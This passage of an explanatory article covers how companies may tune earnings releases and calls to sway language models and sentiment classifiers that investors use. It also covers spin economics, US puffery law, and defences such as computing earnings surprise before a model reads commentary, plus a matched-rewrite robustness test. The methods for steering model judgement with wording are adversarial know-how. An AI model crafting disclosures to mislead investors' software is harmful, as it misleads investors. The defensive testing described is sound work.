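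Ni attributes part of the decline in disclosure to less strategic behaviour by managers, who may see little point in trying to win over a program. They may also put less effort into answering questions that look like spam. The experiment changed who seemed to be asking but not who could read the replies, which were public. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, three months after the last questions were asked, so the registration gives little protection against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

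### What advisers recommend

The communications consultancy FGS Global advises companies to write for machines. Its *How to Write When a Machine is Listening* recommends repeating good news, avoiding words such as "challenge", "headwinds" and "uncertainty", and keeping good and bad news far apart. It gives the example of a 2022 Tesla call in which Elon Musk praised employees for overcoming "supply chain hell", and suggests that the chief executive praise the team and leave the finance chief to mention the supply chain.

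Splitting sentences that mix good and bad news could work on a program that labels one sentence at a time. Suppose a call has 100 sentences, and 20 of them are mixed and get a negative label, so the negative share is 20%. If the company splits each of these into a good sentence and a bad one, the call has 120 sentences, 20 of them negative, and the share falls to 16.7%. A large model that reads the whole call would still find all the bad news, but it would lose the connection that made Tesla's story impressive, which was that the team had succeeded despite the problems.

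The law firm Cooley gives quite different advice. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, Romanek recommends consistent terms, clear headings and exact figures. A company should write that a profit measure "increased 12%" instead of claiming "meaningful progress", and should keep its earnings calls "human and honest". Following this advice would make a report easier for anyone to check. Romanek also suggests monitoring how investors' AI tools rate the report, which could help a company correct misreadings or improve its spin.

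Neither guide shows what companies do. FGS Global sells style guides for AI readers, so it has a commercial reason to stress that wording matters.

### Why expected spin shouldn't fool anyone

Economists have a general argument for why spin might achieve little. Let v be a company's true condition on a numerical scale and s the spin it adds:

tone = v + s
reader's estimate = tone − spin the reader expects

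If every company's report sounds 2 points better than its true condition, readers who know this subtract 2 and every estimate is correct. For example, a company whose true condition is 5 writes a report that sounds like a 7, and readers judge it to be a 5.

Each company still has a reason to add spin when readers discount it. Suppose a manager gains 2 for each point added to the reader's estimate, and s points of spin reduce that gain by s²/2 through legal risk and lost reputation. An extra point of spin then reduces the gain by about s, so the manager adds spin until s is 2. If the company at 5 alone decides to write plainly, readers will still subtract 2 and judge it to be a 3. The manager avoids the 2²/2 = 2 reduction from spin but loses 2 × 2 = 4 from the lower estimate.

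*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) makes this argument about profits. In its model, managers give up good investments to increase current earnings. The market expects this and isn't fooled, but managers do it anyway because the market would expect it even if they stopped. Economists call this signal jamming. By the same reasoning, widespread spin in company wording isn't evidence that spin works.

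The argument depends on readers knowing how much to subtract. Suppose half the companies add 4 points and half add none. The average is still 2, but a reader who subtracts 2 from every score will rate a company whose true score is 5 as a 7 if it added points and a 3 if it didn't.

A cautious reader can do better by giving tone less weight. If true conditions average 5 with a variance of 4, and the amount of spin is unrelated to them and also has a variance of 4, the best straight-line rule is

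estimate = 5 + 0.5 × (tone − 7)

The company that uses spin now gets a 6 and the plain one a 4, so the errors are half as large, but real differences also count for half as much. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) summarises a model by Fischer and Verrecchia with the same logic, in which the market can't fully correct a biased report because it doesn't know the manager's objective.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, add that people differ in how easily they can game a measure. As the rewards for gaming grow, the measure reveals more about that ability and less about what it was meant to measure. Showing the measure to new observers can raise those rewards and so leave existing observers worse informed. If companies spin their reports more because trading programs now read them, human analysts may learn less from them.

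Language models could make spin easier or harder to discount. If every company polishes its prose with the same model, the amount of spin may become more uniform and easier to subtract. But this works only if companies still differ in tone. If a company that merits a 3 out of 10 and one that merits an 8 both polish their reports until they sound like a 10, no reader can tell them apart from tone alone. The similarity that Huang and co-authors found in prepared remarks would be a mild case of this.

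Readers also have to adjust for spin. *Say, Echo, Do* (2026) notes that methods for predicting returns from text, including those that prompt a language model, don't make this adjustment. This needn't matter to a fund that ranks companies by tone, because spin that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. It matters more to someone who asks a chatbot whether a single report sounds strong. A fund that learned its adjustment from past data will also correct too little if spin has since grown. If spin used to add 1 point to each score and now adds 3, subtracting 1 leaves every score 2 points too high.

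### Setting a higher bar

An investor who expects companies to game a test can also design the test with that in mind. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and the applicants then alter themselves to get accepted. Altering themselves lowers their payoff, but acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so an applicant will do it to change the result if the loss is less than 2.

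Suppose an investor wants only companies whose plain tone would score above 6. Each point of spin costs a company 1, and being selected is worth 2. If the published threshold is 6, any company above 4 can spin its way in. If it is 8, a company at 6.5 will add the 1.5 points it needs, but a company at 5.5 would need 2.5 and won't try. The investor gets the right companies, although good ones below 8 now have to exaggerate.

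Hardt and colleagues show that a program can learn nearly the best possible rule for a broad class of costs. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when their assumptions about costs were somewhat wrong. But the cost has to be substantial. If a language model lowers the cost of a point of spin to 0.5, companies can gain by adding almost 4 points, and the threshold has to rise to 10. If spin is free, no threshold based on tone will work. The cost of drafting is now close to zero, so most of the remaining cost has to come from legal risk and reputation.

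### Disclosing less instead

A company that can't control how software will interpret a statement may decide not to make it. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, by Bertomeu and co-authors, models this choice. In the model, a manager knows the company's value and either discloses it truthfully or stays silent. People sometimes miss a disclosure. AI never does, but it makes up a figure that looks like a real disclosure when the company is silent.

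Investors know this can happen, so they discount what the AI reports:

price = share of companies that are silent × their average value + share that disclose × reported value

Suppose company values range evenly from 0 to 100, only AI reads what companies publish, and companies worth less than 50 stay silent. The silent half are worth 25 on average. If the AI reports a value of 80, investors pay only 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 80 = 52.5, because the figure may be invented.

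A company worth exactly 50 gets a price of 37.5 if it discloses. If it stays silent, half the invented figures will be below 50. No company would have disclosed such a low figure, so it reveals that the company stayed silent, and the price is 25. The other half average 75 and lead to an average price of 50. The overall average is again 37.5, so this company gains nothing by disclosing, and weaker companies do better by staying silent.

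If human readers miss one disclosure in five, only companies below about 31 would stay silent. If AI did half the reading, the cut-off would rise to about 39. Companies therefore disclose less as AI does more of the reading, even though the AI never misses a disclosure.

To test this, Bertomeu and co-authors compared companies whose analysts had technical skills or degrees with companies that had no such analysts, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The first group issued less guidance, such as earnings forecasts, after the launch, with a fall of 19.8% relative to the average. Guidance from the two groups had followed similar trends before then. The fall was larger at companies with foreign operations, which are more complicated to analyse. Investors processed the forecasts faster, but share prices didn't reflect significantly more information overall.

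The measure of AI reading is weak. In a survey the paper cites, 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, but so did 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. The study period also ends in 2023. When Bertomeu and co-authors asked GPT-3.5 about companies' forecasts for 2020, its answers were wrong 61.5% of the time when a company had issued no forecast and 23.3% when it had. A 2026 model given the filing should fabricate far less, which would weaken the mechanism. The theoretical model also leaves out tone, because companies in it can't exaggerate.

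### What US law punishes

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A true statement can break the rule if it leaves out something readers need to understand it. Investors who sue must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the statement caused their loss.

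A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) applied this test and restated that generic optimism (which lawyers call "puffery"), forward-looking statements, and opinions generally can't support a claim.

A 1995 law gives forward-looking statements extra protection, known as the safe harbour. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally not liable for a forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if investors can't prove it knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present or the past.

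The company that lost a customer and saw its revenue fall to $46 million would misstate a fact if it wrote "Our customers have all stayed with us". If it forecast revenue of $50 million next year and warned that this depended on replacing the lost contract, the safe harbour would probably apply. If it wrote that it has "strong foundations for the year ahead", a court would probably call this puffery.

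The law therefore makes vague optimism safer than a precise forecast. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), at least a quarter of securities claims rest partly on a company falling short of earlier expectations. If a company follows Cooley's advice and forecasts growth of 4% to 6%, investors can check that forecast and perhaps sue over it. Repeating "growth" and "strengthen", as FGS Global advises, mostly gives them nothing to check or sue over.

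Legal risk still seems to restrain tone. Cao and colleagues found that the move away from negative words was weaker where litigation risk was higher. Upbeat language can also become evidence when results collapse. The D&O Diary expects investors' lawyers to use their own AI tools to look for gaps between a company's tone and its performance, and suggests that directors' insurers do the same.

### Would a reasonable investor's software ignore puffery?

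Courts dismiss puffery because they assume that a reasonable investor gives it no weight. The law professor Peter Huang objected that this assumption ignores how puffery can change human investors' moods. A similar objection applies to language models, and it doesn't require measuring moods. In Khaybullina's experiment, cheerful comments labelled as containing no facts raised the forecasts of even the most number-driven model, so puffery would affect the trades of a fund that acted on those forecasts.

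Courts also rely on context, which software may not have. Sheppard Mullin's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit* describes a 2025 case in which investors sued a drug company over the slogan "Tongue and Done". The court held that the slogan wouldn't mislead reasonable investors, especially given the disclosures that came with it. A model that reads the whole presentation also has those disclosures, but a classifier that labels single sentences doesn't, and a short summary may leave them out.

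But making companies liable for whatever sways a model would cause its own problems. A company can't be expected to know the quirks of every investor's software, such as FinBERT's reaction to "fall between", and a harmless synonym shouldn't become a material fact because one program overreacts to it. A court could also reasonably conclude that an investor who trades on empty phrases is acting unreasonably, whether a person or a program read them. And even a material statement creates liability only if it is false or misleading, which is hard to prove of "strong foundations".

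The legal standard is flexible enough to account for machine readers. Rose (2017) recounts in *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law* that companies have asked for fixed numerical tests of materiality, and that both the SEC and the Supreme Court have refused. The Court feared that bright-line rules would give companies a roadmap for fraud. The puffery doctrine has some of the same weakness, because companies can learn from past rulings which kinds of praise are safe.

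No court appears to have decided whether praise that wouldn't influence a person can be material because it changes a language model's assessment. Intent may be easier to prove than materiality. Gensler (2024), then chair of the SEC, said in a speech that optimising an algorithm to manipulate or defraud the public is fraud. That wouldn't make it illegal to check a draft with ChatGPT, but a company that had a model score 20 drafts and published the one that best concealed a bad quarter would have created a record of its intent, which investors who sued could ask to see.

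## How can an investor make a model harder to sway?

Some tricks have specific remedies, such as a prompt that warns of spin, a standard form for stating probabilities, or software that compares a file with the visible page. An investor who can't predict which trick a company will use needs broader defences, which either keep some of the wording from the model or compare it with something else. But all of them sometimes remove or discount informative wording.

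### Figures first, commentary second

The most direct defence is to work out what the numbers imply before a model reads the company's description of them. Suppose the company that lost its customer announces, "In a year of transition, we delivered revenue of $46 million and built strong foundations for the year ahead." A table further down shows that revenue was $50 million the year before and that the company lost $3 million this year, or $0.30 a share. Analysts had expected revenue of $48 million and a loss of $0.20 a share.

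A model first copies the figures into a form, with the units, the period and the place where it found each one. The investor chooses the entries on the form in advance, so the company can't steer attention towards its best numbers. Ordinary software then does the arithmetic:

surprise (%) = 100 × (reported − expected) ÷ |expected|

Revenue missed by 100 × (46 − 48)/48, or 4.2%, and earnings missed by 100 × (−0.30 + 0.20)/0.20, or 50%. Because of the vertical bars, the software drops the minus sign from the expected figure. Without them, it would report the larger loss as a 50% beat.

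The software first records a provisional view, which here is negative. A model then reads the commentary and can change that view only by citing a new, checkable fact. A signed $5 million contract with a new customer might qualify, but a phrase like "strong foundations" would not.

Yu and colleagues tested the extraction and the arithmetic. GPT-5-mini extracted earnings and revenue from news articles, and a data vendor supplied the forecasts. Extraction errors affected fewer than 2% of announcements and were usually mistakes of scale, such as confusing a per-share figure with a total. Comparing each figure with last year's would catch many of these errors.

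Investors have good reason to do the arithmetic outside the model. The small models that Khaybullina tested often couldn't tell an earnings beat from a miss, and more capable ones make basic mistakes with long texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models to count the specific details in managers' answers on earnings calls and divide by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than double it. Replacing them with the true counts raised the average correlation between the models' results from 0.23 to 0.47. Two models from September 2026 counted much better, but still not exactly.

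The later steps are only reasonable proposals. Nobody seems to have tested whether recording a provisional view makes a model harder to sway. The nearest evidence comes from the versions of each call that Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini to score for tone:

| What the model read | Correlation with next-day return | Simulated return, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original call | 0.11 | 63.6% |
| Call with the surprise stated at the top | 0.06 | 72.0% |
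| Call with every number hidden | 0.07 | 7.0% |

Stating the surprise first made the scores worse at ranking companies overall but slightly better at picking the extreme cases the strategy traded. The managers' wording was the same in every version, so the test can't show whether the model became more resistant to it, but it does suggest that hiding the figures is a mistake.

An investor who ignores everything except checkable facts loses some information, because the tone of real earnings calls helps to predict returns. One compromise is to score tone separately and give it a small fixed weight, which at least limits how far cheerful language can move the result.

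The form has to include the right comparisons. If it had required a comparison with the previous quarter as well as the previous year, the fall would have been visible to the 14 agents that misjudged the revenue forecast in Harris's test.

### Deleting the opinions

An investor can also remove opinions and keep the rest of the text, as Hu and Zhao's filter did with analysts' reports. Compared with deleting only the analyst's rating, the filter raised accuracy from 33.8% to 35.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 27.5% to 34.9% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The gains for OpenAI's models were small.

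The filter deletes every sentence that contains a listed word, including any facts in it. If "disappointed" is on the list, the filter deletes "We are disappointed that our largest customer has left." A company that knew about the filter could exploit this old weakness of word lists by putting an opinionated word in every sentence of bad news, so that the investor's software would remove it. A model that separated facts from opinions within each sentence would be harder to exploit, but it could mistake one for the other.

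Hu and Zhao also retrained small open models to prefer answers that ignored the analyst's opinion, and report that this reduced copying and improved accuracy. However, the model that wrote the "independent" example answers was told how the share had performed, so some of the improvement may come from hindsight in the training examples. Investors usually can't retrain closed models this way.

### What a second model adds

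Models may interpret ambiguous wording differently. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six models rate 133,867 US company headlines from 0 to 100 for their likely effect on the share price. The standard deviation across the six scores averaged 8.4 points for the effect over the next day and 14.6 over the next week.

One headline said that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. Four models rated this as good news for the next day, citing benefits such as more cash and flexibility. The other two rated it as bad news, citing concerns such as lost revenue. Both readings are sensible, since a sale brings in money now and gives up income later. An investor who sees this disagreement has a reason to look up the price and terms instead of trusting any one score.

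Models' scores can also differ for reasons other than the text. Boustanifar and Mansouri gave seven models the answers from 1,946 earnings calls that large US companies held in 2024. OpenAI's model scored Best Buy's political risk at 0.75 because managers had discussed tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen noted the same discussion but gave a score of zero. The scores differed because only one of the two models counted tariffs as political risk.

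The two studies also differ on whether disagreement between models predicts anything. Cheng and colleagues found that when models' disagreement was one standard deviation higher, abnormal trading volume was 4.6% higher the next day, and returns were 0.12% lower over the rest of the week. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between models' disagreement and trading volume, disagreement among analysts, or errors in analysts' forecasts. But their sample was much smaller, and they averaged disagreement over thirteen measures, including the one for which the models miscounted words, so they could easily have missed a useful signal about tone. Disagreement about the tone of a short text is therefore a more promising warning sign than disagreement in general.

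Asking the models how confident they are doesn't help. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, the average correlation between their scores fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48.

Agreement is even harder to interpret, because two language models can share a weakness, just as a language model and a word list can. If a company's slant adds 10 points to both scores, the scores can agree while both are 10 points too high. If it adds 10 points to one and 2 to the other, the investor may notice the 8-point gap, but averaging the scores would still leave 6 points of slant.

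Adding more models has the same limitation. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculate the reliability of a seven-model average as

reliability = V ÷ (V + R/7)

where V is the variation between calls that all the models pick up, and R is the variation from each model's own reaction to particular calls. For tone the result is 0.97 out of a possible 1. But a slant that moves every model is part of V, so it raises the measured reliability. The figure shows that the average ranks calls consistently, not that the ranking is free of spin.

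A second model or measure is most useful if it has different weaknesses from the first. Current models may judge tone too similarly to check one another, since scores from the September 2026 models of OpenAI and Google had a correlation of 0.92. The seven-model average had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Loughran-McDonald word count. A word count is easy to manipulate, but its weaknesses differ from those of the models, and the calculated earnings surprise doesn't depend on wording.

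### Comparing one disclosure with another

Companies describe the same results several times, and the differences can be revealing. *Mixed Messages* (Tabatabaei, 2025) compares 29,583 earnings press releases from large US companies between 2006 and 2023 with the calls about the same results. In its release for the second quarter of 2013, Amazon promoted the Kindle Fire HD, a deal with Viacom and new comedy shows. The scripted part of the call left these out and was more negative. Amazon's shares rose at first, then drifted down over the following quarter.

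Tabatabaei measured tone with the Loughran-McDonald lists and called a text positive if it had more positive words than negative ones. About 90% of calls but only 36% of releases were positive, so an investor who treated every mismatch between the two as a warning would be investigating more than half of all announcements.

A positive release with a negative call is much rarer. The scripted part of the call was negative in only 954 of these cases. Shares of companies with a positive release and a call that was negative in any part returned 1.55 percentage points less over the next two months than shares of companies that were negative in both. Insiders also sold more shares than usual in the week after mixed announcements.

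Tabatabaei argues that managers deliberately send mixed messages. As a check, Tabatabaei had GPT-4.1-mini write a press release from each call in a 2022 sample. Only 8.9% of its releases differed from the call in tone, compared with 68.3% of the real ones. But Tabatabaei had instructed the model to match the call's tone, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. Real releases may also contain more formal language that the word list counts as negative. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the differences aren't random noise than that they are deliberate. An investor can treat a difference in tone as a warning without knowing the motive, although the evidence comes from word counts and may not apply to tone scores from a language model.

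Comparing facts could work better than comparing tone. A model could list every important fact in the annual report and check which ones the press release leaves out, such as the loss of a customer. This would target selective emphasis directly, but no one has published a test of it.

### Did the manager answer the question?

Checking whether managers answered analysts' questions is more useful than comparing the tone of their prepared remarks and live answers. Managers have less control over live answers, but Tabatabaei found both to be positive about 90% of the time. If an analyst asks how much of the lost revenue the company has replaced, and the chief executive says, "We're excited about our pipeline", the tone is positive but the question remains unanswered. *EvasionBench* (2026), a large collection of such exchanges for testing detectors, treats evasion separately from sentiment for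 this reason.

Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025) used GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to look for unanswered questions in 107,564 exchanges from large US companies' earnings calls (*How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*). After calls with more unanswered questions, analysts' forecasts had larger errors, analysts disagreed more and share prices were more volatile.

Detection was inconsistent. Over 100 repeated runs on a sample of 100 exchanges, GPT-4's labels matched 76% of the time and Llama's 69%. An investor should therefore run a detector several times before acting on a single exchange. Only direct refusals were clearly linked to analysts' forecasts. These are the easiest non-answers to spot, and managers sometimes have legal reasons for them. The evidence is weaker for polite evasions, which an investor would most want a model to catch.

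Use of the passive voice may be another clue. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of passive sentences ("mistakes were made") in the question sessions of 105,642 calls. Among companies that beat expectations, the average return on the day was 4.38% for the least passive fifth and 2.74% for the most passive. This discount fully reversed over the next quarter, so investors had overreacted. Among companies that missed expectations, passive language had no effect on the day but predicted poor returns later. Passive language therefore has opposite implications after a beat and after a miss, which is another reason to establish the figures first.

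The sound of the calls may also help. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) combined recordings of the calls with a language model's yes-or-no checklist to predict late filings and similar trouble, and they report that the audio added information beyond the words. Managers can practise their delivery, though, and Cao and colleagues found that managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine readers.

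An investor can also compare an executive's answer with the one a model would predict. Alpha Architect's *Executives vs. Chatbots* summarises a study of 104,932 calls from 2004 to 2020, in which models such as ChatGPT answered the same questions as the executives. Larger gaps between the answers went with good news, later earnings growth and more accurate analysts' forecasts, probably because a model can predict a bland answer but not a new fact. A small gap may therefore be a better reason than a large one to ask a follow-up question, although it could also mean that there was nothing new to report.

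### Hiding the company's name

An investor might remove a company's name so that its reputation doesn't affect the model's judgement. Researchers usually remove names to avoid look-ahead bias. When they test a model on old documents, its training data may include what happened to the share afterwards, which would make its forecasts look better than they are.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how much information is lost when earnings calls are anonymised. They used 7,382 calls from after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. Software replaced names, figures, dates and other identifying details with placeholders, and the models scored the tone of both versions. A regression using GPT-4o-mini's scores explained 13.2% of the variation in announcement-day returns with the original calls and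 12.4% with the anonymised ones. With GPT-4o's scores, the drop was larger, from 13.1% to 10.8%.

Removing numbers and the names of companies and people caused most of the damage, while removing places hardly mattered. Wu and colleagues give the example of an annual income of $10 million, which would be terrible for Apple but might be excellent for a company that had never made a profit. A model can't tell these cases apart when the name and the figure are hidden.

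Anonymising the calls had only a small benefit. Scores tracked returns slightly less closely for older calls, which the models could have seen in training, than for newer ones, so memory was probably not helping. Anonymising also often failed to hide the company. GPT-4o-mini could still name it in 82% of calls after the weakest method and in 19% after the strongest.

Look-ahead bias isn't a concern for an investor reading today's announcement, because no model was trained on tomorrow's share price. Removing the company's name might still reduce the influence of its reputation, which the study didn't isolate, but it could also make strategic wording more effective. The original and anonymised scores differed most when managers' language was vague, which suggests that the model was using names and figures to interpret it. Without them, the model has little besides the wording to base a score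 on. An investor worried about reputation could remove the name but keep the figures.

### A test for the investor's own system

None of these results can tell an investor how easily a particular combination of model, prompt and documents can be swayed. A test with matched rewrites can. The investor might start with 50 announcements, some good and some bad, from after the model's training data ended, and prepare four versions of each:

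- a plain version
- an upbeat version with the same facts
- a second plain version in different words
- a copy of the first plain version with the consensus changed, so that a beat becomes a miss or a miss becomes a beat

The same person or model should write both the plain and upbeat versions, so that a difference in general writing style isn't mistaken for an effect of tone. Software can confirm that the figures match. Two people who don't know the purpose of the test should then check that the first three versions contain the same facts, and the investor should drop any set that either of them rejects. This second check is essential because a rewrite can keep every figure, as the rewritten calls in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* did, but changing "in line with expectations" to "better than expected" would still change the news.

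The system should read each version five times, with the same settings, searches and summaries as in normal use. That makes 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 readings. Each time, it should give both a probability that the share will beat the market and a recommendation. The investor then averages the five probabilities for each version and calculates:

wording effect = upbeat version − first plain version
paraphrase effect = second plain version − first plain version
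fact effect = version with a beat − version with a miss

Suppose the wording effect averages 4 percentage points, the paraphrase effect 0.5 and the fact effect 30. If the wording effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across the 50 announcements, its standard error is 10/√50, or 1.4, and the 95% range is roughly 1.2 to 6.8 points. The upbeat wording has a real effect, but it is less than a seventh of the fact effect. It would still matter to an investor who buys at 60%, because it could lift a share from 57% to 61%.

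Reading each announcement five times shows how much the answers vary when the input stays the same, but the sample is still only 50 announcements. Reading each one a hundred times would give a precise result for those 50 but reveal little more about how the model would respond to a new one.

For recommendations, the direction of the changes matters most, because random variation should improve about as many as it worsens. If the upbeat version improves 12 recommendations and worsens 2, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

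The investor can then repeat the test with a defence in place, such as calculating the surprise first. If the wording effect falls from 4 points to 1 and the fact effect stays near 30, the defence works. If both fall by three-quarters, the system has become less responsive overall. The investor can also keep some announcements back for a final check, since repeatedly adjusting the prompt until it passes may produce one that works only on those 50. Further tests could move the bad news to the end or add a quotation from a happy customer, because a model that is unaffected by cheerful adjectives may still respond to a change of emphasis.
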